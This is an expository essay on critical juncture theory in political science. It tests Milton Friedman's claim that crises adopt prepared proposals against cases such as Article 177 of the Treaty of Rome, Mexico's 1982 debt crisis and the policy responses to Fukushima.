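# Critical junctures: contingency, preparation and lasting institutional change

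## Institutions, path dependence and the idea that crises adopt ready-made proposals

Critical juncture theory is a body of work in political science, with branches in sociology and economics, about how political arrangements arise and why they last. It starts from the premise that most arrangements change little for long periods. In occasional short periods, called critical junctures, the usual constraints loosen, people have more choice than normal, and their choices shape politics for decades or even centuries. Scholars have used the idea to explain why countries have different party systems, why some became democracies and others dictatorships, and why some are rich and others poor. The theory is most developed in historical institutionalism, the school of political science that explains institutions by the timing and order of past events.

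People who write policy proposals are sometimes advised to have them ready before a crisis, on the grounds that governments in a crisis turn to whatever is available. The economist Milton Friedman gave this advice its best-known wording in 1982. Whether research on critical junctures supports him depends on exactly what he claimed, and on some terms that political scientists developed for other purposes.

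### Institutions, structure and agency

In this literature, an institution is a lasting set of rules or an organization that shapes what political actors can do. The political scientist Giovanni Capoccia, in *Critical Junctures*, counts organizations, formal rules and public policies as institutions, along with larger configurations such as a political regime. A trade union, a pension law, a treaty and parliamentary democracy are all institutions in this sense.

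Structure means the impersonal conditions under which people act, such as how a country makes its living, which classes and alliances exist, what most people believe, and how the state organizes its powers. Agency means the capacity of particular people to make a difference through their decisions. Structural explanations and those based on agency differ over Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which widened the right to vote. In a structural account, the Act resulted from pressure that had built up over decades. Capoccia contrasts this with the work of Thomas Ertman, who found that demand for reform had risen and fallen since the mid-eighteenth century without producing any. Ertman attributes the timing of the reform to decisions by a handful of politicians, above all the Duke of Wellington and Robert Peel.

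The idea that institutions stay stable for long periods and change in short upheavals is older than critical juncture theory. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, find it in Karl Polanyi's 1944 history of the market economy and in the "branching tree" that Sidney Verba used in 1971 to describe how early political choices send countries down different paths. Social scientists also borrowed from biology, where Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould had proposed in 1972 that species stay stable for long periods and change in bursts. Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture by how much more likely than usual people's choices are to affect the outcome. Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, apply the idea to one common trajectory, innovation followed by stability, and say they are not proposing a general model of political change.

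### From structure to choice

Lipset and Rokkan brought the idea of critical junctures into comparative politics in *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments* (1967), where they asked why Western European countries had such different parties. They traced the differences to cleavages, the deep and lasting social divisions around which parties form, and traced the cleavages to three forks in each nation's past. During the Reformation, rulers either took control of a national church or stayed allied with Rome. After the French Revolution, states and churches fought over who would run mass schooling. In the early Industrial Revolution, the people building the nation-state sided either with landowners or with the cities. Three forks with two branches each give eight possible patterns of alliance and opposition, which Lipset and Rokkan matched to actual countries.

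Lipset and Rokkan describe hardly anyone making a decision. They referred to "decisions and developments" at critical junctures, but they also wrote that the early struggles between church and state "determined the structure of national politics" three hundred years later. They added that the party systems of the 1960s still reflected, with few exceptions, the cleavages of the 1920s, a claim now known as the freezing hypothesis.

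Hooghe and Marks (2024), in *How does the education cleavage stack up against classic cleavages*, reject the belief that the party systems of the mid-1960s had frozen. Emanuele and Marino (2025), in *Lipset and Rokkan meet data*, examined whether the parties on each cleavage in 17 countries were strong at the polls and whether few voters switched sides. They found inconclusive evidence that the cleavages had stabilized between the 1920s and the 1960s. The founding example of a lasting legacy is therefore less secure than its reputation suggests, though the doubt is more about how stable the pattern was than about its origins.

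Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier turned the approach into an explicit method in *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* (1991). In their sequence, a cleavage or crisis grows out of earlier conditions and triggers a critical juncture, which leaves a legacy that must eventually end. They applied this method to eight Latin American countries at the time when each state first made a sustained and at least partly successful attempt to support and shape an organized labour movement. In some countries authoritarian governments controlled and demobilized workers, while in others reformers under a democratic regime mobilized them. This difference influenced the kind of regime each country later had.

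Collier and Collier wrote that some junctures left the people making these choices "considerable discretion", while in others the choice looked "deeply embedded in antecedent conditions". Collier and Munck recount that in the Colliers' own cases, landowners' earlier control over rural labour corresponded substantially to how each state then dealt with its unions.

James Mahoney put more emphasis on choice. In a 2002 study of Central America, he defined a critical juncture as a choice point, when actors adopt one of two or more options made available by earlier history. He wrote of "willful actors" who shape outcomes more freely than they can in normal times. A year later, Evan Lieberman similarly argued that Brazil and South Africa had plausible alternatives when they settled their constitutions, and that with other choices they would have built very different tax systems.

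Capoccia describes this development as a change of standpoint. Lipset and Rokkan looked back from the end of the story, where the path taken tends to look like the only one. Mahoney and Lieberman tried to view the juncture from the moment when several paths were still open. Dan Slater and Erica Simmons instead argued in 2010 for putting more weight back on differences between countries before the juncture. Collier and Munck (2022), in *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research*, report that many scholars would rather investigate how much free choice there was in each case than write it into the definition.

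### Path dependence

The fork matters because of path dependence, a process in which early steps make it progressively harder to switch to an alternative that was once available. An everyday example is the side of the road people drive on. The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and no rule exists. Each driver gains by doing what most others do, so if one side gets ahead by luck, the other drivers follow, and after that anyone who switches alone is worse off. In 2000 Mahoney defined path dependence more strictly, as contingent events followed by a chain with "deterministic properties" (quoted in the Understanding Society blog post *Path dependency and contingency*, 2012). Capoccia and Kelemen accept that such patterns are hard to reverse but dispute Arthur's account of how they start. In France, some years of confusion ended when Paris got an official keep-right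 rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests then carried the French standard to the Low Countries, Germany, Poland and beyond. People with the power to impose a rule did so, and luck among drivers had little to do with it.

### What Friedman claimed

Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) argues for free markets and limited government. The famous passage about crises comes from the preface he added to the 1982 reissue, though it is often dated 1962, for instance on the United Nations Development Programme page *Quote Milton Friedman*. The later date matters because by then Friedman was looking back on what his proposals had and had not achieved.

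Milton Friedman argued that a "tyranny of the status quo" holds most government arrangements in place, and that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change. When a crisis comes, he wrote, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He therefore thought people like himself should develop alternatives to existing policies and keep them available "until the politically impossible becomes politically inevitable".

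Scholars of gradual change dispute the claim that real change needs a crisis. The preparation thesis is the separate claim that what governments adopt in a crisis depends on which proposals people developed before it. Someone could accept the preparation thesis and still think that plenty of reform happens in quiet times.

Friedman is more modest in the rest of the preface than in the widely quoted passage. He wrote that experience, not his book or Friedrich Hayek's, had turned opinion against big government, and he cited the disappointments of Russia and China, the Vietnam War, inflation and high taxes. His best illustration is that Barry Goldwater lost the 1964 US presidential election overwhelmingly, while Ronald Reagan won overwhelmingly in 1980 with what Friedman called essentially the same programme and the same message. The ideas were available both times, but circumstances had changed.

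Friedman's book listed fourteen government activities that he thought unjustified, among them tariffs, price supports and peacetime conscription. When he wrote the new preface, he counted only conscription as ended, and he did not regard even that victory as final. On many of the others, the country had moved further from his principles. Reagan had only just taken office, so the count was early, but it covered the inflation and disillusion of the 1970s, which Friedman credited with changing people's minds. He conceded that this change of opinion had so far had "little practical effect".

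### Three things "depend" could mean

In most crises several incompatible proposals are available, so the supply of prepared ideas does not by itself determine the outcome. Friedman's free-market ideas competed with Keynesian and socialist ones that had more supporters and better access to government. His claim that the actions taken in a crisis "depend" on the ideas lying around can be read strongly, to mean that the crisis and the available proposals together settle what happens next, and his phrase "politically inevitable" suggests this reading. Anyone who defends it has to add a rule for which proposal wins, such as the most fully worked out one, and the claim then depends mostly on whether that rule is correct.

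A weaker reading is that prepared ideas only limit the options. Governments in a crisis have no time to invent policies, so they choose from what exists, but their choice depends on who holds office, who can build a coalition and who has the army. This fits Friedman's remark that the basic function of books like his was to "keep options open". Keeping the existing arrangement is also always an option, though reformers tend to forget it, and it requires no drafting.

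An even weaker claim is that preparing a plan in advance only makes it more likely to pass. The plan can still lose to the status quo or to something officials put together quickly.

The stronger readings imply the weaker ones. If the stock of prepared proposals determines which proposal wins, the winner must come from that stock. If every winner comes from the stock, joining it improves the chances of any proposal that could win. The weaker readings do not imply the stronger ones, so evidence for the weakest is easily mistaken for evidence for the strongest. The adoption of a prepared plan, for example, is consistent with all of them.

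If two countries faced similar crises with the same proposals available but ended up with different institutions, that would be evidence against the claim that available proposals determine the outcome. A major institution invented during a crisis would be evidence against the claim that crises only select from existing proposals. No single case can refute the claim that having a proposal ready makes its adoption more likely. Testing that claim requires comparing many crises, including those in which someone had a plan ready but it was not adopted. These cases are often poorly documented because people seldom write the history of failed plans.

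The debate over structure and choice affects which reading is right. If Lipset and Rokkan's approach is broadly correct, and conditions set long before a crisis do most to determine the outcome, then the winning proposal succeeds because it suits the existing classes and alliances, and the people who wrote it deserve less credit. Preparation might speed up the proposal's adoption or improve its drafting, but it would seldom change the direction of reform.

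If Mahoney, Capoccia and Kelemen are right that powerful people have real alternatives in a critical juncture, then the existing stock of ideas cannot have determined what they chose. It could still have limited their options. Capoccia and Kelemen insist that the options in a juncture are never unlimited and that prior conditions set their range, and finished proposals could well be one such condition. But their argument does not require every option to have existed on paper beforehand, and people with unusual freedom to choose may also be freer than usual to improvise.

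A prepared proposal fits neither camp's account neatly. It starts as someone's deliberate work, and so as a product of agency, but by the time a crisis arrives it is one of the circumstances that ministers and officials face, along with the state of the treasury and the public mood. Friedman's admirers and the sceptics disagree about whether the proposal then has any effect that those other circumstances would not have had without it. Path dependence makes the question more important for both. When a choice later becomes very hard to undo, even a small shift in the odds at the moment of choosing can justify years of work on a plan that will probably never be used.

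## How a critical juncture is defined and measured

In 2007, Capoccia and Kelemen tried to specify how far the odds shift at a critical juncture and whose decisions shift them. By then scholars had applied the idea to welfare states, trade unions, banking rules and the end of the Cold War, but most had used it casually, as a label for the point where their account begins. Capoccia and Kelemen define critical junctures as relatively short periods in which there is a "substantially heightened probability" that people's choices will affect the outcome under study. By this they mean that the period is short compared with the process it starts, and that the probability is higher during the period than before or after it.

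Decisions must have more power during a critical juncture than after it, so the choices made then have to narrow those available later. If later decisions were just as powerful, the next government could undo the last one's work and no legacy would form. The crisis does not have to be large or dramatic. A quiet negotiation among lawyers can meet the definition, while a war that leaves ministers with only one workable option does not.

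### Critical for which institution?

A period can be critical only for a particular institution, and Capoccia and Kelemen complain that scholars often call a few years of upheaval a critical juncture without naming the institution. A crisis can remake a country's party system and leave its type of regime, or the way interest groups deal with the state, much as before. Capoccia and Kelemen quote Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen, who observed that there is often "considerable continuity through and in spite of historical break points". A single institution can also go through a critical juncture while the rest of the country is calm.

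A crisis can open some institutions to change and leave others closed. This complicates Friedman's advice, because he wrote as though a crisis puts existing policy in general up for revision. Someone who has spent ten years on a plan for pensions may gain nothing from a banking collapse that leaves pension law untouched. Anyone testing the preparation thesis first has to establish that the institution was open to change. Otherwise they will count a plan as a failure when it could not have been adopted, or credit preparation for a reform in a field that happened to be the only one open.

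### How long a juncture can last

Capoccia and Kelemen set no maximum number of years for a critical juncture. They write that a decade could sensibly be the critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for an outcome one year later. They also warn that the longer a period lasts, the more likely it is that old constraints return or new ones form, and then people are no longer choosing freely.

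Some of the best-known examples look doubtful by this standard. The junctures in Collier and Collier's study of Latin America lasted between nine and twenty-three years, and Bruce Ackerman's "constitutional moments" in American history lasted up to a decade. A government that takes office in the twentieth year of a juncture inherits nineteen years of earlier decisions, so it is hard to see why it would have unusual freedom. Capoccia and Kelemen would prefer that scholars study particular decisions by powerful people within short periods.

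A tipping point can look like a critical juncture because both end in rapid change. In a tipping point, a cause builds up slowly until it passes a threshold, and the outcome then changes fast. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 was a tipping point if decades of mounting pressure produced it, but a critical juncture if Ertman's rival account of Wellington and Peel is right. Historians cannot tell which it was from the events of 1832 alone. They need to look at whether the probability of reform climbed steadily in the years before.

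Capoccia and Kelemen concede that someone acting on the verge of a tipping point might have forestalled it. But if the underlying pressure is still there the following year, such a decision mostly delays the change, whereas a decision made in a critical juncture changes the direction of events. They also borrow a scheme from the political scientist Paul Pierson, who sorted explanations by how long the cause takes to operate and how long the outcome takes to appear. A critical juncture has a brief cause, and a path-dependent process fills the gap between that cause and the outcome.

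### Near misses

Collier and Collier defined a critical juncture as "a period of significant change", and many scholars likewise treat change as part of the definition. Capoccia and Kelemen think this is a mistake, because if several outcomes are open, one of them is a return to the old arrangement. They count periods that end this way as critical junctures and call them near misses, provided that change was possible and plausible, and that people considered and rejected it at a time of high uncertainty.

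Their main argument is that a researcher who looks only at crises that ended in change cannot tell which features of those crises produced it, because there is nothing to compare them with. In *Defending Democracy* (2005), Capoccia compared European democracies that collapsed between the world wars with others that survived serious crises, which let him identify decisions that distinguished the two groups. One complication is that such cases are not independent. Politicians facing a fascist party in the later 1930s knew what had happened in countries that had faced one earlier, and could adjust.

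If the definition of a critical juncture includes change, studies will exclude crises in which a plan was ready but the government restored the old rules. Any test of the preparation thesis needs those crises, so the thesis is especially vulnerable to this selection bias.

Counting near misses makes critical junctures harder to identify, though. Change leaves behind a new law or constitution that anyone can find, while a near miss leaves at best a record that people debated an alternative. A generous historian could find a lost opportunity in almost any tense month. Capoccia and Kelemen answer that there may be as much evidence about the options people discussed and discarded as about those they adopted. This is probably right for a cabinet that keeps minutes, but many important bodies don't keep any.

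### Powerful people and small events

Political scientists borrowed the idea of path dependence from economists, who gave little weight to decisive moments or decisive people. In Brian Arthur's example of an island where drivers come to favour one side of the road, trivial accidents, such as a dog running into the road, decide which side. Capoccia and Kelemen accept that one could describe political change the same way, as many small chance events, but they object that this leaves out power. In most political junctures, a few leaders, officials or judges have far more influence than everyone else, and they deliberately use it to steer towards an arrangement that suits them.

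Capoccia and Kelemen accept that a coincidence of unrelated events can influence what powerful people decide and what results from it, but they reject the view that the choice itself is merely random. Researchers therefore need to reconstruct who could decide, what options those people had and which ones they turned down. It also follows that a proposal's author is seldom the person whose choice counts, unless the author also takes part in the decision.

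### The criticalness formula

Historians often disagree about which of several junctures in the same country mattered most for a later outcome. Each can tell a convincing story, and a single study may contain more than one juncture: Julia Lynch's work on pensions in Italy and the Netherlands has two for each country. To compare them, Capoccia and Kelemen propose a measure they call criticalness:

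C = [(P1 − P0) / (1 − ln P1)] × ln(T1 / T0)

- P0 is the lowest probability of the outcome immediately before or during the juncture.
- P1 is the probability of the outcome after the juncture.
- T0 is how long the juncture lasted.
- T1 is the time from the end of the juncture to the outcome.

The part in square brackets is the probability jump, which is the rise in the outcome's probability, P1 − P0, divided by 1 − ln P1, where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the divisor is larger than 1 and shrinks the rise, especially when the outcome is still doubtful afterwards. A rise from 0.4 to 0.9 counts as 0.45, while an equal rise from 0.1 to 0.6 counts as only 0.33. Capoccia and Kelemen wanted this adjustment because a juncture settles more when it leaves the outcome nearly certain than when it leaves it in doubt.

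The other part, ln(T1/T0), is the temporal leverage, which measures how long the effect lasted relative to the length of the juncture. If the juncture lasted as long as the period that followed, the ratio is 1, so its logarithm and the score are both 0. If the juncture lasted longer, the score is negative, and Capoccia and Kelemen say the period was not a critical juncture for that outcome. They take the logarithm to discount the effect of time. Without it, events in the remote past would get the highest scores even if they had barely changed the probability of anything. If the outcome arrives at the moment the juncture ends, T1 is zero and the score is meaningless. They accept this because a path-dependent process needs time to run.

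They illustrate the idea with a decision taken years before an outcome, which raised its probability from 0.1 to 0.6, and a decision taken hours before, which raised it from 0.9 to 0.95. Adding assumed durations to similar cases shows how the formula works. If the early juncture lasts one year and the outcome follows twenty years later, the probability jump is 0.5 divided by 1.51, or 0.33, the logarithm of 20 is about 3.00, and the score is about 0.99. If the late decision takes one day and the outcome follows two days later, the jump is 0.05 divided by 1.05, or 0.048, the logarithm of 2 is 0.69, and the score is about 0.03. The early juncture is therefore about thirty times as critical, which agrees with what most historians would say without a formula.

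Suppose a second historian decides that the real choice in the early juncture took place in a single day, perhaps the day of a vote, and that the rest of the year was preliminary. Twenty years is about 7,300 days, and the logarithm of 7,300 is 8.9, so the score rises from 0.99 to about 2.94 even though the events and probabilities are the same. With one-day dating, a decision that raised the probability from 0.1 to only a third would match the original score of 0.99.

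The probability jump can never exceed 1, while temporal leverage has no upper limit, so whoever dates a juncture most narrowly gets the highest score. Capoccia and Kelemen welcome this up to a point, because they want scholars to examine specific decisions instead of vague eras. But narrow dating is also the easiest way to make a favourite decision look important. And because temporal leverage depends only on the ratio of the two durations, it is the same for a ten-year juncture with an outcome a century later as for a one-year juncture with an outcome after ten years. Yet by Capoccia and Kelemen's own argument, people's freedom is unlikely to last ten years.

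Near misses can score above zero because P0 is the lowest probability reached during the juncture, not the probability at the outset. For example, a crisis might cut a democracy's chance of lasting another twenty years from 0.9 to 0.3, and its leaders might bring it back to 0.9 within a year. The score is about 1.6, well above that of the one-year juncture that raised an outcome's probability from 0.1 to 0.6. It would be zero if P0 were the probability at the start of the crisis, because the democracy's chance ended where it began.

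Capoccia and Kelemen leave a gap between their definition and their formula. The definition concerns the probability that people's choices will affect an outcome, but the formula measures how much the probability of the outcome itself rose. An earthquake or a leader's sudden illness can greatly raise that probability, and so give the period a high score, without anyone choosing anything. Researchers can therefore use the formula to rank periods only after showing by other means that choices caused the rise.

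Capoccia and Kelemen say they do not want historians to calculate scores, since nobody can put exact probabilities on the past. They offer the formula as a heuristic that makes explicit what historians already do when they argue over whose turning point mattered more. In its simplest form, the formula is a grid. Historians using it should look first for junctures in which both the probability jump and the temporal leverage were high, and justify any interest in the others. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* addresses the same problem without such a score. History supplies only one actual case, so the paper examines how an event is related to an outcome across a set of possible cases, most of which never happened.

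### Article 177 and the rulings of 1963 and 1964

Capoccia and Kelemen's most detailed comparison concerns the European Union, which began as an organization based on treaties between states and became something close to a federation, with the treaties functioning as its constitution. Most experts on European law describe this change as gradual. Capoccia and Kelemen identify two periods that might have been critical junctures: the negotiation of one clause in the Treaty of Rome, and two famous judgments of the European Court of Justice a few years later. In their view, the negotiation was a critical juncture, but the judgments arguably were not.

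The clause, Article 177, let any national court hearing a case involving European law ask the European Court how to interpret that law, and required courts of final appeal to do so. It gave several groups a reason to strengthen the Court. The questions brought the judges in Luxembourg a steady supply of cases, from which they built precedents. National judges gained a possible ally in the Court for their domestic conflicts, and litigants could use European law against policies they disliked at home. Each group's use of the procedure made it more useful to the others, and Capoccia and Kelemen think this is why the process was so hard to stop.

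They also argue that the clause could easily have been left out and that the governments did not foresee its effects. For this they rely on Keohane, Moravcsik and Slaughter, who had called it an incidental provision suggested by "a low-level German customs official". Rasmussen (2023), in *Between Constraints and Innovation*, instead uses archives to trace the clause to Nicola Catalano, an Italian state attorney who had worked in the legal service of the European Coal and Steel Community and wanted a federal Europe. Catalano sat on the small committee of mostly legal experts that drafted the treaty. In December 1956, two days after the committee began discussing how to enforce European law, he proposed letting national courts refer questions to the European Court.

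Rasmussen finds that Catalano took the mechanism mainly from Italy's new constitutional court, which had held its first hearing that April, and partly from the Coal and Steel treaty, rather than inventing it in those two days. This fits the weaker reading of the preparation thesis fairly well, which is that people in a hurry adapt what exists. But nobody had prepared the Italian system for this purpose, and the committee changed Catalano's plan a good deal. It removed the European Court's proposed power to judge whether member states were applying European law correctly, and it let all national courts refer questions, although Catalano had wanted only the highest ones to do so. The committee weighed three versions, and the heads of the national delegations approved one on 23–24 January 1957, apparently with little discussion.

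The committee kept no minutes, so Rasmussen reconstructed its debate from successive drafts and a German delegate's reports. He supports Capoccia and Kelemen on the main point, that hardly anyone except Catalano understood what the clause might do. Pierre Pescatore, another member of the committee, later expected European law to grow mainly through legislation, and apparently did not think that judgments prompted by Article 177 would be crucial. But the case fits poorly with the claim that powerful people steer junctures towards outcomes they want. The governments had the power, and they approved a text whose consequences they did not foresee. Catalano did foresee them, and he had influence because he was on the drafting committee.

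The first of the two judgments came in February 1963. The Dutch authorities had changed the customs classification of a product, which raised the duty on it, and the transport company Van Gend en Loos objected that the treaty forbade such increases. A Dutch court used Article 177 to ask the European Court whether a company could rely on the treaty in a national court. According to European Sources Online, the European Court ruled that it could, a doctrine lawyers call direct effect, against the opinion of its Advocate General (the official who advises the judges) and of three of the six member states. In July 1964, in Costa v ENEL, the Court added the doctrine of supremacy, under which European law prevails over national laws that conflict with it.

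Capoccia and Kelemen agree that the European legal system could not have developed as it did without the doctrines of direct effect and supremacy. But they give two reasons to doubt that 1963 and 1964, when the Court announced them, were a critical juncture. First, a doctrine takes hold only when other courts accept it, and these were not established across the member states until 1979, which makes the juncture sixteen years long. Second, the Court had a lasting interest in extending its own power and a regular supply of cases in which to do it, so it might well have announced the doctrines a few years later if it had not done so then.

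Later research on the judges casts some doubt on the second argument. Reestman and Claes (2014), in *For History's Sake*, report that the 1963 decision passed by four votes to three, with the Court's president, André Donner, voting against it. A court this divided did not have a settled interest in expanding its power. One judge in the majority, Alberto Trabucchi, had advised his colleagues to leave supremacy aside for the moment, because German and Italian courts would find direct effect hard enough to accept. When the Court took up supremacy in 1964, the vote was reportedly unanimous, but Reestman and Claes have this only at second hand, and the Court's deliberations remain secret.

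A close vote does not by itself prove that a different vote would have changed Europe's later history. According to *The 'Van Gend en Loos moment'*, the small circle of lawyers who specialized in European law had been expecting such a ruling for a couple of years, which suggests that the question would have returned. Capoccia and Kelemen imagine a Court that had not yet announced direct effect, but the likelier alternative in 1963 was a four-to-three decision against it. Later judges would then have had to overturn that precedent, and governments would have had strong reasons to defend it. Maastricht University's *Van Gend en Loos case* notes that lawyers and historians still disagree about whether the ruling was revolutionary or followed from the treaties as designed.

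The argument about dates is weaker still, because Capoccia and Kelemen date the two periods by different standards. They extend the judgments to 1979 because national courts took that long to accept them. But they date Article 177 to the treaty negotiations, even though it also depended on national courts, several of them in countries with no tradition of judicial review. An example with invented probabilities shows that the choice of dates can change which period scores higher. Suppose Article 177 raised the chance of a European constitution of this kind from 0.1 to 0.4, the judgments raised it from 0.4 to 0.8, and the outcome is the system as it stood in 2007. With six weeks for drafting the clause and sixteen years for the judgments, Article 177 scores about 0.95 and the judgments about 0.18. If the judgments took only the seventeen months between February 1963 and July 1964, they score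 about 1.1.

The best argument for Article 177's importance is that the 1963 judgment depended on it. Van Gend en Loos could not have sued the Dutch state directly in Luxembourg, since the treaty's ordinary enforcement procedure was open only to governments and the European Commission, and it carried no penalties. Without Article 177, the company's complaint would have ended in a Dutch court. But the clause did not make the judgment likely. Rasmussen argues that the drafters meant national courts to keep control over how European law applied at home, and that the judges departed from this plan. If Donner's side had won one more vote, Article 177 might have remained roughly what most of its drafters thought it was, a procedure for keeping interpretations consistent.

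## What opens a juncture and what decides its outcome

Article 177 was possible because six governments were writing a treaty. In an ordinary year nobody, including Catalano, could have settled how their courts would deal with European law. The clause also depended on someone on the drafting committee wanting it, as Catalano did. Without him, the negotiations would probably still have produced a treaty, but perhaps not that clause.

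Capoccia and Kelemen's definition uses one phrase about heightened probability to cover both what opens a juncture and what decides its outcome. The political scientist Hillel David Soifer separated the two in *What is a Critical Juncture?* (2009), a conference paper that became a 2012 article, *The Causal Logic of Critical Junctures*. He complained that scholars had often used the idea but had never worked out its causal logic.

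### Permissive and productive conditions

Permissive conditions are changes that loosen constraints and so make a large institutional change possible. They are necessary for a critical juncture but do not determine its outcome. Productive conditions are the factors that do so once constraints are loose.

In Soifer's account, a juncture begins when permissive conditions weaken something that normally blocks change. While that constraint is weak, productive conditions push towards one outcome. The juncture ends when the permissive conditions disappear. If something then keeps the outcome in place, the period was a critical juncture.

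Historians can use this sequence to date a juncture without choosing the dates that best suit their argument. Article 177 became possible when the six governments began negotiating in June 1956, and the juncture ended when they signed the treaty in March 1957. It therefore lasted about nine months, not the six weeks the drafters needed. With the same invented probabilities as before, this longer duration lowers the clause's criticalness score from 0.95 to about 0.66.

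Soifer is mainly interested in divergence, where similar cases end up with different institutions. A shock that hits several countries alike cannot explain why they differ afterwards, so the explanation must include something that varied between them. Rinscheid, Eberlein and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Junctures Become Critical?*, applied this reasoning to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan. They compared Japan, Germany and Canada, which relied on nuclear power to a similar degree and ran similar technical risks. Germany changed its law to abandon nuclear power, Canada did not, and Japan eventually returned to business as usual.

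Each kind of condition can be present or absent, which gives four combinations:

| Permissive conditions | Productive conditions | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Critical juncture, if the outcome lasts | German nuclear policy after Fukushima |
| Present | Absent | Crisis without change | Japanese nuclear policy after Fukushima |
| Absent | Present | Incremental change | European law, if the Court extended it case by case |
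| Absent | Absent | Continuity | Japanese nuclear policy before Fukushima |

Incremental change fits awkwardly here because Soifer defines productive conditions as working inside an opening, so they should not exist without one. They can exist without one only if the term covers anything that pushes towards a particular outcome, such as a determined minister or a new idea, whether or not the usual constraints hold. A determined minister who gets an amendment in a normal year might get a new system in a juncture.

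A "crisis without change" may still involve some change in policy. Hogan (2019), in *The Critical Juncture Concept's Evolving Capacity to Explain Policy Change*, uses Peter Hall's distinction between adjusting a policy's settings, replacing its instruments and changing its goals. A crisis can bring new settings and instruments while the goals stay the same. After Fukushima, for example, Japan passed a law to promote renewable energy through guaranteed prices but kept its reactors.

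Soifer leaves open what kind of factor a productive condition must be. Capoccia reports that Soifer calls himself "agnostic" on whether choices or structural conditions matter more during a juncture. A productive condition can be a prime minister's change of mind or the balance between industry and its opponents. Both sides in the debate over structure and choice can therefore use the scheme, but it does not settle the debate.

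### Mexico in 1982

Hogan traces one juncture, Mexico's change of economic policy in 1982, from its origins to its legacy. He uses his own framework, but the case is easy to describe in Soifer's terms.

Since the 1940s Mexico had followed import substitution, using tariffs to protect domestic industry so that its products would replace imports. Oil discoveries in the late 1970s let the government put off dealing with the policy's problems. It spent more than it earned and borrowed 78 billion dollars. Then oil prices fell and American interest rates rose, and on 13 August 1982 the government announced that it could not meet interest payments due within days.

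The default was the permissive condition. It discredited the old policy and cut off the loans that had paid for it. But Hogan also observes that the government had few options left, even though a permissive condition is supposed to loosen constraints. The default made it easier for Mexico's leaders to abandon import substitution but harder for them to afford expensive policies. Since a crisis can loosen one constraint while tightening another, anyone who claims that a crisis opened a juncture needs to say which constraint it loosened.

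Hogan relies on the political scientist Jeffrey Legro for the productive condition. Legro divides a change of ideas into two steps, in which people first lose faith in the old approach and then unite around a replacement. If they cannot agree on a replacement, they may return to the old approach. In Mexico, Miguel de la Madrid, a fiscal conservative, won the presidency in 1982 and supplied the replacement. He took his ministers from the conservative wing of the ruling party, drew up a first budget meant to halve the deficit, sold public enterprises and opened the economy to foreign trade and investment.

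The default did not determine this direction. In September 1982, with the crisis at its height, the outgoing president, José López Portillo, nationalized the country's private banks. De la Madrid faced the same emergency a few months later and moved in nearly the opposite direction. But the ruling party had chosen him as its candidate in 1981, before the default, so part of the productive condition was in place before the juncture had fully opened. Hogan attributes the nomination to a conservative shift inside the party.

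The end of the juncture is harder to date. Mexico's debt troubles outlasted de la Madrid's six-year term, so if the debt crisis was the permissive condition, the juncture lasted at least six years under Soifer's rule. Yet the range of realistic choices had narrowed well before then, as the government adopted successive austerity budgets and committed itself to a programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

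It is clearer why the new policy lasted. It strengthened the people with most reason to defend it. Because recovery depended on private business, business gained better access to the government and more influence over economic policy. Looser rules on foreign investment also let Mexican firms form ties with foreign ones.

### How to tell that a constraint has loosened

Historians can easily fall into circular reasoning when they apply this scheme. They see a large change, infer that constraints must have loosened, and then explain the change by the loosening. The claim that large change requires permissive conditions then becomes true by definition. The early framework that Hogan criticizes had a similar weakness, since it treated any crisis followed by a big enough policy change as a critical juncture, without specifying any step between the two.

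To avoid circular reasoning, a researcher has to first identify the constraint, meaning who or what was blocking change and how. The evidence that it weakened should date from before the outcome and be of a kind that would exist even if the old arrangement had survived.

Most of Hogan's indicators for Mexico pass this test. The government could not pay its creditors, American banks stopped lending to Mexican companies, and the peso was devalued twice. These events would be on record whatever de la Madrid had done next. But Hogan also counts the 4.2% fall in national output in 1983. By then the new government had begun its austerity programme, so the fall may partly result from the change it is supposed to help explain.

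Rinscheid and colleagues used internet searches to test for their permissive condition. They found that searches about nuclear power jumped in all three countries shortly after the accident, and concluded that the shock was present in each. This evidence is independent of the outcome, but it only measures attention, which can rise without giving ministers more freedom to close plants.

Their other data, 1,956 coded statements about nuclear policy from one leading newspaper in each country, are more informative. They linked the people and organizations that took the same positions. In the year before the accident, nearly everyone in the Japanese debate belonged to one dense cluster of ministries, utilities, manufacturers and business federations, known as the "nuclear village". Afterwards the cluster split into three groups. One still defended nuclear power as safe, another wanted stress tests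 and a review of safety standards, and a third, including Prime Minister Naoto Kan, wanted to phase nuclear power out. This split is good evidence that a constraint had loosened, because Japan kept its reactors and so nobody could have inferred the loosening from the result.

In Canada, Rinscheid and colleagues found only 45 relevant articles in about four years, compared with 313 in ten months in Germany. Two months after the accident, the volume of Canadian debate had almost returned to its earlier level. They treat Canada as a country where change was possible in principle but did not happen. It seems more likely that the window there barely opened. If so, Canada is a case of plain continuity, and we can learn little from it about what productive conditions do.

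Physical damage can also serve as a marker. *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, a study of two centuries of flood policy in Switzerland, identifies three floods, in 1868, 1987 and 2005, that each led to a basic change of approach. Unlike the other floods, these three did heavy economic damage when people inclined towards change were already active in flood policy. Damage is a better marker than a legal amendment because an official can add it up before anyone amends the law. But the official still cannot tell from the damage whose resistance to change the flood weakened.

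Another approach is to look at what people believed at the time. Ewing and Krawatzek examined British parliamentary speeches from 1811 to 2019 for language that marked a moment as a possible turning point, because they think hindsight leads scholars to underrate the role of individuals. But they found that politicians used the word "crisis" strategically, so a minister who declares a crisis may be trying to create an opportunity for change that does not yet exist.

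Junctures can also open gradually. Barzachka argues that no outside shock can account for Brexit, and that the opening developed over time from causes inside and outside the existing arrangements, together with political choices. Soifer's definition allows for this, since it requires a constraint to loosen but does not specify how fast.

Explanations based on productive conditions can also be circular. Rinscheid and colleagues explain institutional change by a "joint belief shift", in which a few central figures stop supporting the old rules and enough others follow. Once most of a country's political and business leaders have come to support a nuclear phase-out, it is nearly accomplished, so the shift alone explains little. The useful part of their argument is about why such a shift spreads in one country and stalls in another.

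### What closes a window

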